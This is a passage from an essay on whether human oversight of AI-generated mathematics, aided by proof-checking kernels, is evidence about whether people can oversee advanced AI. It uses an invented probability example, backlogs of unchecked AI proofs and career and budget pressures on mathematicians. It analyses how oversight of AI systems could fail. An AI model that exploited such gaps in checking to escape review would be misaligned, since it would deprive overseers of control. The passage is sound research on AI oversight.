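The comparison works as an illustration. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how people can know that a result is correct without understanding it, and OpenAI's October manuscripts show how quickly a backlog can form. But these examples are too comforting unless they come with the caveats that most AI work can't be checked by a proof kernel and that AI agents act without waiting for review.

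The forecast that other fields will have the same experience as mathematics is much weaker. How people respond to a backlog depends partly on whether a machine can check the work, whether the work can wait, and who can order a halt, all of which vary greatly between fields. A hospital that can't verify an AI system's advice might refuse to use it, while mathematicians would be willing to use an unchecked lemma for a week.

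A narrower forecast is more convincing. In fields where machines can check the work, people will probably run short of good statements of what to prove once proofs are easy to produce. This shortage has already begun in software, as Tolmach and Klaus describe.

Borretti's bleaker forecast is about competition between firms, so it doesn't depend on kernels. The cryptography pause is evidence that governments can interrupt such competition when they think national security is at stake. But one recent case can't show that they will do so in other fields or keep it up for long.

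Osano argues that AI is unlike calculators, but he writes that the failure of this reassuring analogy doesn't prove the pessimists right. Likewise, the differences between mathematics and advanced AI remove a reason to expect the same outcome in both, without showing that the outcomes will differ.

### Why failure would be stronger evidence than success

The argument from the easier case partly holds. Failure in mathematics would still be a bad sign for advanced AI, but success would be much weaker evidence, because it may be due to the kernels.

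An example with 2,000 possible futures shows how lopsided the evidence is. Suppose people can oversee advanced AI in 1,000 of them and can't in the other 1,000. Suppose also that mathematicians can still oversee AI mathematics in 950 of the first group and, because they have proof-checking kernels and plenty of time, in 700 of the second.

| What happens in mathematics | Futures where people can oversee advanced AI | Futures where they can't | Chance that they can |
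|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians keep oversight | 950 | 700 | 58% |
| Mathematicians lose oversight | 50 | 300 | 14% |

In an invented example, an observer puts the chance at 50% before learning whether mathematicians succeed. Their success raises it only to 58%, while their failure lowers it to 14%. The same pattern holds whenever mathematicians would probably succeed in either kind of future.

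The lesson for other fields also depends on what the mathematicians fail at. If they kept relying on false results despite having good kernels, that would be a bad sign for fields without kernels. If they could no longer understand new number theory, that would be weaker evidence about other fields, because a kernel does little to help anyone understand a proof, and understanding may not be easier in mathematics than elsewhere. Number theory can be harder to grasp than a bridge, and the people who approve a bridge don't need to understand everything about it.

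### Would mathematicians fail for reasons of their own?

Mathematicians might lose oversight for reasons unrelated to how hard AI is to oversee. Hiring committees reward new theorems more than careful refereeing, so people neglect refereeing. Universities also cut mathematics to save money. Park gives the example of West Virginia University, which voted in 2023 to end its master's and doctoral programmes in mathematics because of a budget deficit. That decision came before AI systems could prove major theorems. If enough universities did the same, there would be too few people to check proofs, even if checking them were easy.

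This reply greatly weakens the evidence from failure. Suppose mathematicians lose oversight in 30% of all the imaginary futures because of credit, careers or budgets, whatever else happens. They then keep it in 665 of the futures where people can oversee advanced AI and lose it in 335. In the futures where people can't, mathematicians keep oversight in 490 and lose it in 510. If mathematicians keep oversight, the chance that people can oversee advanced AI is still 58%. If they lose it, the chance falls only to about 40%, instead of 14%.

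Some of these reasons also apply to AI companies, which reward people for being first and may give less credit for careful checking than for a new model. If mathematicians fell behind because they preferred announcing results to checking them, AI companies should worry. They could learn much less from a failure caused by a university's budget deficit, since they can afford to hire checkers.

The best way to tell the explanations apart would be to remove the causes peculiar to mathematics and see whether the backlog remained. Park proposes publicly funded offices of mathematical assurance, modelled on air-safety investigators, whose mathematicians would examine AI reasoning used in infrastructure, medicine, finance and cryptography. They would have secure jobs and no need to publish theorems. If these offices still couldn't keep up, career incentives would be a poor explanation for the backlog,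 and the failure would be much stronger evidence about advanced AI.

Events in late 2026 offer a rough comparison. Five weeks after OpenAI released its October manuscripts, nobody had systematically tested their Lean code. Around the same time, companies responded to a few mathematical findings that threatened encryption by restricting access and speeding up changes to their own systems, and the NSA sought a pause. The difference suggests that part of the mathematicians' backlog exists because few powerful people would suffer if it grew. But the NSA had only a few findings to assess, and outsiders can't yet tell how well it judged them. Overseers of advanced AI might face high stakes and thousands of results at the same time.
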